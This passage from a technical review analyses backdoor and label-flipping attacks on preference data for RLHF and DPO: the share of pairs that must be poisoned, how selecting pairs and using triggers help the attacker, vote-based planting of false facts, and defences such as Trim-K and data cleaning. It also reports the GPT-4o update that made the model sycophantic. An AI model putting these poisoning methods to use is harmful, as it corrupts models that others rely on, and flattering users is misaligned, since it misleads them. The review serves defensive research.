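| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, then PPO | Nothing about the model | Up to 10% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, random pairs | DPO, and PPO in one comparison | Nothing about the model | Up to 5% with a trigger, 50% without, 10% in the comparison with PPO |
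| Pathmanathan and colleagues, selected pairs | DPO | The dataset, and a model trained on its clean version | Up to 5% with a trigger, 25% without |
| Fu and colleagues | Mainly DPO | Nothing about the model | 3% or 5% |
| Nika and colleagues | DPO and RLHF, in theory | The data, the reference model and the training method | Derived from the theory |
| Yang and colleagues | DPO, mainly in theory | The data, the features and the training objective | Derived from the theory |

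### Getting a backdoor through PPO

Rando and Tramèr used Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Each poisoned pair had the trigger in the prompt and a label that favoured the more harmful response. The attacker wanted a model that behaves safely on ordinary prompts but complies with any harmful request that includes the trigger.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, it scored the harmless response higher on about 75% of test pairs. When the trigger was present, poisoning 0.5% of the data (212 pairs) lowered this to 44%, and poisoning 4% lowered it to about 30%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not drop noticeably even with 10% of the pairs poisoned, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

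Transferring the backdoor to the language model required poisoning about 5% of the data, ten times as much as for the reward model. Smaller amounts were enough if training ran for more epochs or the attack covered only one harmful topic. The attacker does not write or label the responses during PPO, so the model has to produce a harmful response to a triggered prompt before the reward model can reinforce it. A larger share of poisoned pairs gives PPO more triggered prompts to train on and increases the reward model's confidence in its wrong scores.

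The 5% figure also assumes that the developer reuses the labelled prompts in the PPO stage. InstructGPT's PPO stage used another set of prompts, and an attacker with no access to that set could not put the trigger there. DPO has no second stage, so poisoned pairs train the language model directly. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and a different one label the responses, which would help with either method.

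### The claim that DPO needs 0.5% and PPO needs 4%

An often-quoted comparison holds that an attacker can plant a backdoor in DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the data, while PPO requires at least 4%. It comes from Pathmanathan and colleagues, who ran the DPO experiments themselves and took the PPO figure from Rando and Tramèr. (Rando and Tramèr's own figure is "around 5%".)

The two numbers come from different attacks. Rando and Tramèr mostly poisoned random pairs. For the 0.5% figure, Pathmanathan and colleagues used a DPO model already trained on the clean dataset to select influential pairs to poison. When they poisoned random pairs instead, the attack on DPO also required poisoning about 4% to 5% of the data, and they conclude that DPO is no more vulnerable than PPO to random poisoning. Their direct comparison of the two methods, with 10% of pairs poisoned at random, is consistent with that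 conclusion.

Even the 0.5% figure depends on the model and the measure. The table shows results after five epochs of DPO on models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated responses to triggered prompts from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The reward gap is the difference in reward between responses with and without the trigger, as scored by a reward model trained on clean data. Higher numbers mean a stronger backdoor on both measures.

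| Model and measure | 0.5% random | 0.5% selected | 1% selected | 4% random | 5% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, GPT-4 rating | 2.26 | 3.42 | 3.46 | 3.43 | 2.93 |
| Llama 2, reward gap | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| Mistral, reward gap | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Gemma, reward gap | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 6.27 |

Poisoning a selected 0.5% of pairs matched poisoning a random 4% only for Llama 2, and only by GPT-4's rating. On Mistral and Gemma, it had about half the effect of the random 4%. Poisoning a selected 1%, however, came close to or exceeded the random 4% in every row. The evidence is therefore stronger that selection reduces the number of poisoned pairs needed by a factor of four than by a factor of eight. The advantage of selection also depended on long training. After two epochs, GPT-4 rated Llama 2 almost the same with 0.5% selected pairs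 (2.09) as with 0.5% random pairs (1.99).

The attacker also needs to know which model the developer will train. The most influential 0.5% of pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22% with each other. An annotator who guessed the wrong model would probably lose much of the advantage.

Rando and Tramèr poisoned the pairs with the largest reward gap and found that this lowered the reward model's accuracy barely more than poisoning random pairs did. Pathmanathan and colleagues cite this as evidence that selecting pairs did not help against PPO, but it covers only the reward model. Randomly poisoning 0.5% of the data had already broken the reward model, so selection could add little. The difficult step was getting the backdoor from the reward model into the language model, and reward-model accuracy does not measure whether selection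 makes that step easier. Pathmanathan and colleagues only suspect that PPO's two stages protect it. Testing this would require training a model with PPO on the selected pairs and judging its responses.

### Large differences between models

Fu and colleagues' results are another reason to doubt any single threshold. They edited the preferred responses in 3% of the Anthropic pairs to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, added a trigger to the prompts, and trained 22 models with DPO. They measured how much more often each model mentioned the target when the trigger was present than a model trained on clean data did.

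Averaged over the four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen1.5-14B. It also varied by target within a model. With the same share of poisoned data, Llama-2-7B mentioned Tesla 4 points more often and Trump 96 points more often. When the trigger was absent, most models stayed within two points of a clean model.

Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Llama 2 family, the increase fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion. Fu and colleagues also found that triggers absent from the poisoned data could set off the planted behaviour, which makes it harder to find a backdoor by searching the data for a suspicious phrase.

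### Attacks without a trigger

Attacks that only reverse labels need far more data than attacks that also use a trigger. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments with Mistral 7B, reversing a selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as reversing 50% at random. Even 25% is more than 10,000 labels, which they consider impractical for a real attacker. Poisoning random pairs with a trigger also worked better than poisoning selected pairs without one.

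Reversing half of the labels at random makes all of them uninformative, which removes the information that would have taught the model to be harmless but does not teach it to be harmful. An attacker who chooses which pairs to reverse achieves roughly the same result with half as many reversals.

A trigger is efficient because it separates the poisoned pairs from the rest. If 5% of pairs contain the trigger and all of them have reversed labels, the flip rate is 5% overall but 100% among triggered prompts, so no correctly labelled pairs with the trigger offset the reversed ones. Loss functions that assume one flip rate for the whole dataset cannot correct this. With ε set to 0.05, rDPO would push the model even further towards the harmful response on triggered prompts, as it does towards long answers when annotators favour them.

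Filtering by loss also failed. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained Mistral on data with 5% poisoned pairs and removed the 10% of pairs with the highest loss, but this missed most of the poison. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the selected poisoned pairs but few of the random ones. A likely reason is that the model quickly learns the link between trigger and label, which gives the poisoned pairs a low loss. Methods such as ROPO, which treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label, would then keep those pairs. Two other filters, which use the model's embeddings or gradients, did not separate the poisoned pairs either.

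### A theorem that favours DPO

Nika and colleagues reach a result that seems to conflict with the 0.5% claim. They consider an attacker who adds pairs to an existing dataset in order to steer the trained model to a chosen target policy. Let N_DPO and N_RLHF be the smallest numbers of added pairs that succeed against each method. For models that score responses by a weighted sum of features, they prove that

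N_DPO ≥ c · N_RLHF

When the model gives a single response to each prompt, c is

c = [ λ(D − t)² − 0.28n ] / [ λR² + 2nR ]

Here n is the number of existing pairs, D is the distance between the parameters of the target policy and those of the reference model, and t is the error the attacker will accept. R is the size of the reward weights that would produce the target policy, and λ is the strength of an extra penalty on large parameter changes. The numerator comes from a lower bound on the number of pairs needed to attack DPO, and the denominator comes from an upper bound on the number needed to attack RLHF.

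D and c both grow as the target moves away from the reference model. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO tends more strongly than RLHF to stay near the reference model under attack.

When 0.28n is at least λ(D − t)², c is zero or negative and the inequality is uninformative, because it does not rule out that the attacker needs no pairs at all. The term in n appears because the existing pairs might already favour the attacker's target. If c lies between 0 and 1, the theorem still does not show that DPO is harder to attack. With 1,000 existing pairs, λ = 1, R = 1 and a negligible t, c becomes positive at a distance of about 17 and exceeds 1 only at about 48. With 100,000 pairs, both thresholds are ten times as high. R also tends to be larger for more distant targets, which raises the second threshold further.

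The result also depends on λ, the strength of the penalty. In this version of DPO, the penalty pulls the parameters towards the reference model, whereas the corresponding penalty in RLHF pulls the reward weights towards zero. Standard DPO has no such penalty, so λ is zero and the inequality is always uninformative.

The theorem and the poisoning experiments are compatible because they compare different things. Nika and colleagues let the attacker add the best possible pairs against both methods, while the 0.5% claim compares selected pairs for DPO with random pairs for PPO. Their attacker invents new pairs, whereas the attackers in the experiments relabel existing ones. Nika and colleagues also assume that the reinforcement learning stage finds the best policy for the poisoned reward. This assumption leaves out the main obstacle in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, where a thoroughly corrupted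 reward model often failed to produce a corrupted language model.

### How many labels an attacker must flip

Nika and colleagues left label flipping to future work. Yang and colleagues analyse it for DPO, in the same kind of simplified model. As explained earlier, each flip in such a model changes the gradient by a fixed amount throughout training. To make training settle at a target policy, the flips together must cancel the pull of the clean labels at that point. If that pull has size G and the attacker tolerates a remaining pull of τ, then

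number of flips ≥ (G − τ) / 2β

For G = 100, β = 0.1 and a negligible τ, the attacker needs at least 500 flips. Real attacks usually need more, because the bound assumes that every flip has the greatest possible effect and pushes in exactly the right direction. G is a sum over all pairs, so doubling the dataset by adding similar pairs roughly doubles the minimum number of flips and leaves the minimum share of flipped pairs about the same.

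A low β makes each flip weaker, but it also weakens the pull of the clean labels, so G falls too. A low β therefore doesn't necessarily protect the model, and the bound is compatible with Pathmanathan and colleagues' finding that DPO was easier to poison at a low β.

A second result takes the direction of the flips into account. No attack with K flips can succeed if

(G − τ)² > B² [ K + μK(K − 1) ]

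where B is the largest effect of any single flip and μ is the greatest similarity between the effects of any two flips, from 0 to 1. In the same example, with B = 0.2, a similarity of 1 rules out attacks with fewer than 500 flips. A similarity of 0.1 rules out attacks with up to 1,576, because flips that push in different directions add up more slowly. Varied comparisons therefore make a dataset harder to poison. The test is fragile, though, since two nearly identical comparisons anywhere in the dataset bring μ close to 1. Yang and colleagues also give a version based on the combined geometry of all the pairs, which does not depend on the two most similar ones.

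Failing these tests does not prove that an attack exists. Deciding whether any set of flips reaches a given target is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This difficulty offers little protection in easy cases. On 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with a target built to be reachable by seven flips, both of Yang and colleagues' search methods found all seven in under a second. After retraining, the policy was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the attacker's target.

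They note that linear reward models have the same fixed-shift property. The counting argument therefore also applies to the first stage of RLHF and does not by itself favour either method.

### Removing the pairs that could do most harm

In October 2026, the same three researchers proposed a defence called Trim-K. The developer assumes that an attacker has flipped at most K labels and removes the K pairs whose flips would change the gradient most, which are the pairs whose two responses differ most. The choice of pairs does not depend on their labels, so the developer needs neither clean data nor a way to identify the wrong labels. A milder version, Soft-Trim-K, gives these pairs less weight instead of removing them.

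Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the gradient is at most the sum of two parts. One is the information lost with the removed pairs, which the developer pays even if nobody attacked. The other is the effect of any flips that remain, which is at most

Kδ / (N − K)

where N is the number of pairs and δ is the largest effect that a flip of any remaining pair could have. The guarantee holds for every attack with up to K flips, but it fails if the attacker flipped more.

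They tested the defence on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford dataset with 30% of labels flipped, which they describe as a stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. They trained a linear model on fixed text embeddings. The table shows its KL divergence from a model trained with standard DPO on clean labels, so lower is better. The "largest-effect" attack flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes, and the "targeted" attack steers the model towards a chosen policy. "Penalty" is a quadratic penalty on moving away from the reference model.

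| Method | No flips | Random flips | Largest-effect flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
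| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The zeros for Trim-K in the first column apply to a developer who knows there was no attack and removes nothing. A developer who wrongly assumes that 30% of the labels are flipped and trims clean data gets 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.007 with Soft-Trim-K. Both figures are modest, at less than half of the damage from random flips in this test.

Against the targeted attack, plain Trim-K did worse than no defence. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and also discarded many informative clean pairs. Adding the penalty lowered the divergence to 0.118, but the penalty alone gave 0.130, so the penalty accounted for most of the improvement.

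rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, where it ended up nearly four times as far from the clean model as standard DPO. Its correction assumes random errors, so it failed here as it does under length bias. WDPO, designed for changes in the population of annotators, had the lowest divergence under the targeted attack. It was almost as far from the clean model with no flips at all, however, so its stability has a price.

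Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. When 5% of labels were flipped, every version defended with the penalty ended up further from the clean model than undefended DPO. On the Anthropic data, the divergence was 0.039 with the penalty and 0.015 without it. Once 20% of labels were flipped, the penalized versions were closer to the clean model than undefended DPO. All these figures measure closeness to a clean model, not response quality, and the attacks did not use triggers.

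### Attackers who watch the model change

An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset has to choose every label before training starts. In the linear models above, watching the training run would not help the attacker, because the effect of each flip never changes. The effect does change in neural networks. To test how much this matters to a defender, Yang and colleagues updated Trim-K's ranking every 500 steps in a small neural network. This helped the defender little, raising the share of attacked pairs removed from 41% to 44% and lowering the divergence from the clean model from 0.297 to 0.294. An attacker might gain more from knowing the current state of the model.

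With a frozen reward model, an attacker can observe the language model during PPO but can't supply more labels. If training collects fresh labels, a malicious annotator can test the latest model, see whether the planted behaviour has appeared, and decide where to place the next wrong label. Di and colleagues showed with a lower bound that some damage is unavoidable if the attacker also sees each current pair and its true label.

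Fresh labels also help counter the attack, but only if honest annotators encounter the planted behaviour. Suppose an attacker supplies 5% of the labels in every round and tries to make the model rude. Rude responses then appear on ordinary prompts, and the honest annotators who supply the other 95% mostly reject them. If the attacker instead ties the rudeness to a secret trigger, honest annotators will probably never type it, so the attacker supplies all the labels on triggered prompts. Collecting more labels from everyone else then does not correct the backdoor.

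An attacker who can only label responses depends on the model to write harmful ones. Rando and Tramèr's annotator chose between two responses from a model without safety training, so one was often harmful. After some rounds of training, the model may refuse a harmful request in both responses, leaving the attacker nothing harmful to promote. Early rounds are therefore the best time to attack, especially if the developer keeps old pairs in the training data. If a system learns from user votes, anyone with an account can attack it in the same way.

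## Errors and bias in feedback from real annotators and users

Researchers who flip labels on purpose know which ones are wrong, but they have no record of the errors in real feedback. When two people choose different responses, one of them may have misread the text, or they may want different things from a response. People can also share biases, so their labels may agree and still be wrong.

### Where the figure of 20–40% comes from

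Papers on noise-tolerant training often assume that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy. Liang and colleagues say many studies have observed this range, and they cite Gao and colleagues among them. Gao and colleagues define a noisy label as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as an expert's choice, but most of the rates they collected from earlier work come from comparing labels with other fallible labels.

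One estimate of the error rate among human annotators, 19% to 37%, is attributed to crowd workers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). That experiment used 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, whom the paper counts as experts. Pairs of them agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner, and 63% when a tie counted as a third possible answer. Subtracting these figures from 100% gives 19% and 37%, so both ends of the range measure how often experts disagreed with each other.

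The ranges for AI judges (15% to 41%) and reward models (21% to 37%) measure disagreement with human labels, so a model that correctly rejects a human mistake still counts as noisy. Another common figure, 25%, comes from Wang and colleagues, whose ten reward models contradicted about that share of the labels in Anthropic's data. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) treats this figure as the dataset's known noise rate.

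The measured noise rate of preference labels can depend heavily on whose labels serve as the reference. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports an example with 209 pairs, each labeled "better", "same" or "worse". AI labels matched those of trained in-house annotators 64% of the time and those of outside annotators 44% of the time, so the same AI labels would count as 36% or 56% noisy.

### From agreement to an error rate

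Suppose two annotators each pick the wrong response with probability ε, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A = (1 − ε)² + ε², which gives ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. The formula gives an error rate of about 17% per labeller. This is lower than the 28% disagreement rate because either labeller's mistake can cause a disagreement.

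The table applies the formula to other measurements. The InstructGPT figures come from Ouyang and colleagues, and the Anthropic figure from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

| Who compared responses | Agreement | Error rate if every disagreement is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| MT-bench experts, ties excluded | 81% | 11% |
| InstructGPT, labellers outside the training project | 77.3% | 13% |
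| InstructGPT, training labellers | 72.6% | 16% |
| Summary labellers | 72% | 17% |
| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 25% |

The last row assumes that the researchers erred as often as the crowdworkers. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%.

These error rates don't hold if some disagreements are differences of taste. If 44% of pairs had an obvious winner and people split evenly on the other 56%, they would agree 72% of the time without making any mistakes. Annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly would also agree 72% of the time if every pair had a reward gap of 1.6.

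Even splits in preference cannot fully explain the disagreement in the summarization data. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If even splits caused all the disagreement, a majority vote would bring no gain. If everyone, including the researchers, made independent errors 17% of the time, a majority vote would raise agreement to 78%, close to the observed 77%. But the numbers would be the same if 17% of people held a minority preference on every pair, so majority voting cannot distinguish errors from differences in taste.

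Whether annotators change their minds is better evidence that some disagreements are mistakes. The researchers on the summarization project agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some may have deferred to colleagues, but others had probably missed something in the text. On MT-bench, when experts saw GPT-4 judgements they had disagreed with, they were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases.

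The summarization researchers also measured agreement on the closely matched responses that online training tends to produce. They agreed with each other 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same model after reinforcement learning. They agreed 80% of the time on the easiest, which were between a summary from an earlier model and one written by a person. If every disagreement were a mistake, the error rate would be 23% on the hard pairs and 11% on the easy ones, and the hard pairs would need twice as many labels for the same statistical precision.

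### Taste and unclear questions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why annotators disagree. They used two datasets with several labels per pair, and found diverging preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and coded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Different preferences about response length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Prompts with two reasonable readings contributed to 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which one annotator might miss or consider minor, contributed to 14% and 24%.

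Reward models trained on majority labels lose much of the information about annotator disagreement. On HelpSteer2, where annotators score responses from 1 to 5, one such model separated the two responses by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, and by 1.34 points even when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

Losses that correct for wrong labels can erase real disagreement among annotators. Suppose 83% of people prefer one response and nobody makes a mistake. Two randomly chosen annotators will then agree about 72% of the time. A developer who attributes the disagreement to a 17% flip rate and applies rDPO will treat the preference as unanimous, and training will widen the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards without limit.

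Some disagreement between annotators comes from the question they are asked. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates causes in the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that they interact. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when one label had to cover both helpfulness and safety. When they judged each separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. Even within instruction following, *HREF* (2024) found that human agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

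Whether a label is wrong also depends on the annotator's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement from those who supply independent evidence. A label that departs from the designers' view is an error in the first role, but in the second it may be the information the designers wanted. Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so its 63% agreement rate is a poor measure of their mistakes.

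### Biases that many labels share

On news articles, the summarization labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to a human-written summary, with average scores of 6.23 and 5.54 out of 7. The three sentences were about 50% longer. Adjusting for length with a regression lowered their score to 5.68, so length accounted for about four-fifths of the gap. But in 20 cases where labellers strongly preferred the longer text, the researchers found that 13 of the human summaries omitted a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. A preference for length can therefore be partly a bias and partly a preference for fuller coverage.

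Biases also vary between groups of people. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break text representations into interpretable features, to find what annotators reward. It found that Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, whereas Anthropic's annotators disfavour both. Users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

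AI judges have other biases besides favouring a response for its position in the pair. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* found that they can prefer a list padded with rephrased items and can accept a wrong solution to a maths problem that they would solve correctly on their own. When GPT-4 first wrote its own answer and used it as a reference, it failed on 3 of 20 such judgements instead of 14.

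These errors may not cancel out between judges. On votes from Chatbot Arena, with ties excluded, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with each other 94% to 96% of the time but with users only 83% to 87%. If the users were right and the judges erred independently, two judges would agree only about 74% of the time. So either the judges share most of their errors, or many user votes were mistakes that all three judges avoided. We can't tell which from the agreement rates alone, so a developer who averages several AI judges should not assume that their errors are independent.

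### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals scored the model's responses during reinforcement learning. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User votes sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI thinks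 they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless separately can together lead reinforcement learning to favour flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores an honest response 1 point above a flattering one, while user votes score it 2 points below. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on user votes, the honest response leads by 0.4. One change shifts the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, which cuts the lead to 0.1. A second change shifts them to 0.6 and 0.4, which puts the flattering response ahead by 0.2, so reinforcement learning will favour it.

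Before release, offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update because the users had reacted well. Their reactions were short-term judgements, like the votes used in training, so they probably had the same bias. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

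The case is good evidence that a bias in real users' votes can survive a large developer's checks, but weak evidence about online training itself. OpenAI published no run without the vote signal and no comparison with an offline method trained on the same votes, and DPO might also have learned to flatter from them. The account also omits how votes became scores for new responses. Users could hardly have voted on every response generated during training, so OpenAI presumably used a model fitted to earlier votes. The case would then be an example of reward-model RL rather than fresh-label training.

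### False facts planted through user votes

Users can also skew feedback deliberately, unlike the flattery, which no one intended. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can write prompts and vote on responses but cannot write the responses. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails, then upvotes the false statement whenever it appears. One false statement described an invented animal called a wag.

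In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes instead of pairs. Of the 2,000 training examples, 10% were poisoned and the rest came from UltraFeedback. The researchers then tested the model without the coin-flip instruction.

| Planted content | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Multiple choice | 5% | 51% |
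| Invented animal, with the test question added to the attack prompt | Multiple choice | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | 34% | 80.7% |
| Insecure code | Multiple choice | – | 53% |
| Insecure code | Writing code | – | 60% |

Scores on a general knowledge benchmark barely changed, so a routine capability test would have missed the attack. The effect persisted when honest feedback was added. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned votes all push in one direction, while votes on unrelated topics do little to oppose them.

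The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For the invented animal and the financial news, it had no effect with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant, perhaps because the model could already write it.

Hillel and colleagues call the results with DPO comparable to those with KTO, but the DPO figures are far lower. For DPO, they report poisoned choices at 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers, but it is unclear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase. The attack affected both methods, and a single DPO configuration is not enough to show that DPO resists it better.

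The votes came from simulated interaction logs, and both methods trained on the stored data. The experiment therefore tests offline training on user feedback, not live training where the attacker could adapt to each new model.

### Cleaning a stored dataset

With a stored dataset, a developer can change the suspect labels, retrain and compare the two models. Yeh and Li tested 13 ways of cleaning such data on four datasets. The table shows the average scores that a separate reward model gave to Llama3-8B after DPO, for two ways of finding suspect pairs. The vote used six public reward models and marked a pair as suspect when more than half of them contradicted its label. Scores are comparable only within a column.

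| Treatment | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove pairs | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove pairs | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip labels | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing pairs by majority vote was the only one of the 13 methods that raised the score on all four datasets. Flipping the labels of the same pairs did worse than removing them on every dataset. Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect HelpSteer2 pairs and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Flipping the label cannot fix a poor prompt, and some of the labels were already correct.

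Cleaning also helped other offline methods. Removal by majority vote raised the score in 30 of the 32 combinations of eight training methods and four datasets. These included all four combinations with rDPO, so cleaning can help even when the loss already corrects for noise. Yeh and Li did not test PPO or fresh labels.

In Yeh and Li's benchmark, reward models chose the pairs to remove and another reward model scored the results, so shared biases could inflate the gains. Nobody knew which labels were wrong, so the benchmark cannot measure how many errors each method caught. Yeh and Li report that removing 20% to 30% of pairs works best, but on UltraFeedback one method based on reward gaps lowered the score at every share from 10% to 40%.

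Removing data can also discard useful labels. In the summarization project, removing labellers with low agreement did not help the reward model, and removing low-confidence labels made it less accurate. Those labellers had passed a training process, so their weaker labels may still have been right more often than not.

Voting among models is unlikely to catch a shared bias, so a developer has to look for the bias directly. Movva and colleagues audited the LMArena data, found votes for harmful responses, and relabelled those examples. This improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

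### Monitoring a live stream of feedback

New votes can correct a model's old mistakes, but labellers' standards may change over time. The summarization researchers worried about such drift over months of work, so in most batches they had labellers compare summaries from a fixed early model with human-written ones. A change in how often labellers preferred the human summary would have signalled drift, but the rate stayed roughly constant. With 400 such comparisons and a usual rate of 80%, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so a lasting shift of 5 points would probably be noticeable.

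This kind of check detects broad changes in taste but not an attack on one topic. Limiting how much each source can contribute might help against such an attack, although Hillel and colleagues tested no defences. Their results suggest setting the limit as a number of votes rather than a percentage. In a pool of 10,000 votes, a cap of 1% per account would still let one account cast 100 poisoned votes, about as many as their diluted attack used. With a cap of 10 votes, the attacker would need ten accounts to cast that many.

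Held-out checks need to measure something other than what users vote for. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good, and add a test phase with volunteers. It has not published evidence of how well these measures work. In *RSI Arena* (2026), AI agents retrain their own models on users' votes. The paper reports human ratings with and without an adjustment for style, which helps show whether a model has improved or only learned a writing style that wins votes.

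A developer can also make a live stream of votes easier to repair by storing each vote with its source, its date and the version of the model that wrote the response. If the developer later finds a bias or an attack, they can remove the affected votes and retrain from a model version that predates them. Restoring an old model without removing those votes leaves the same errors in the data for the next round of training.
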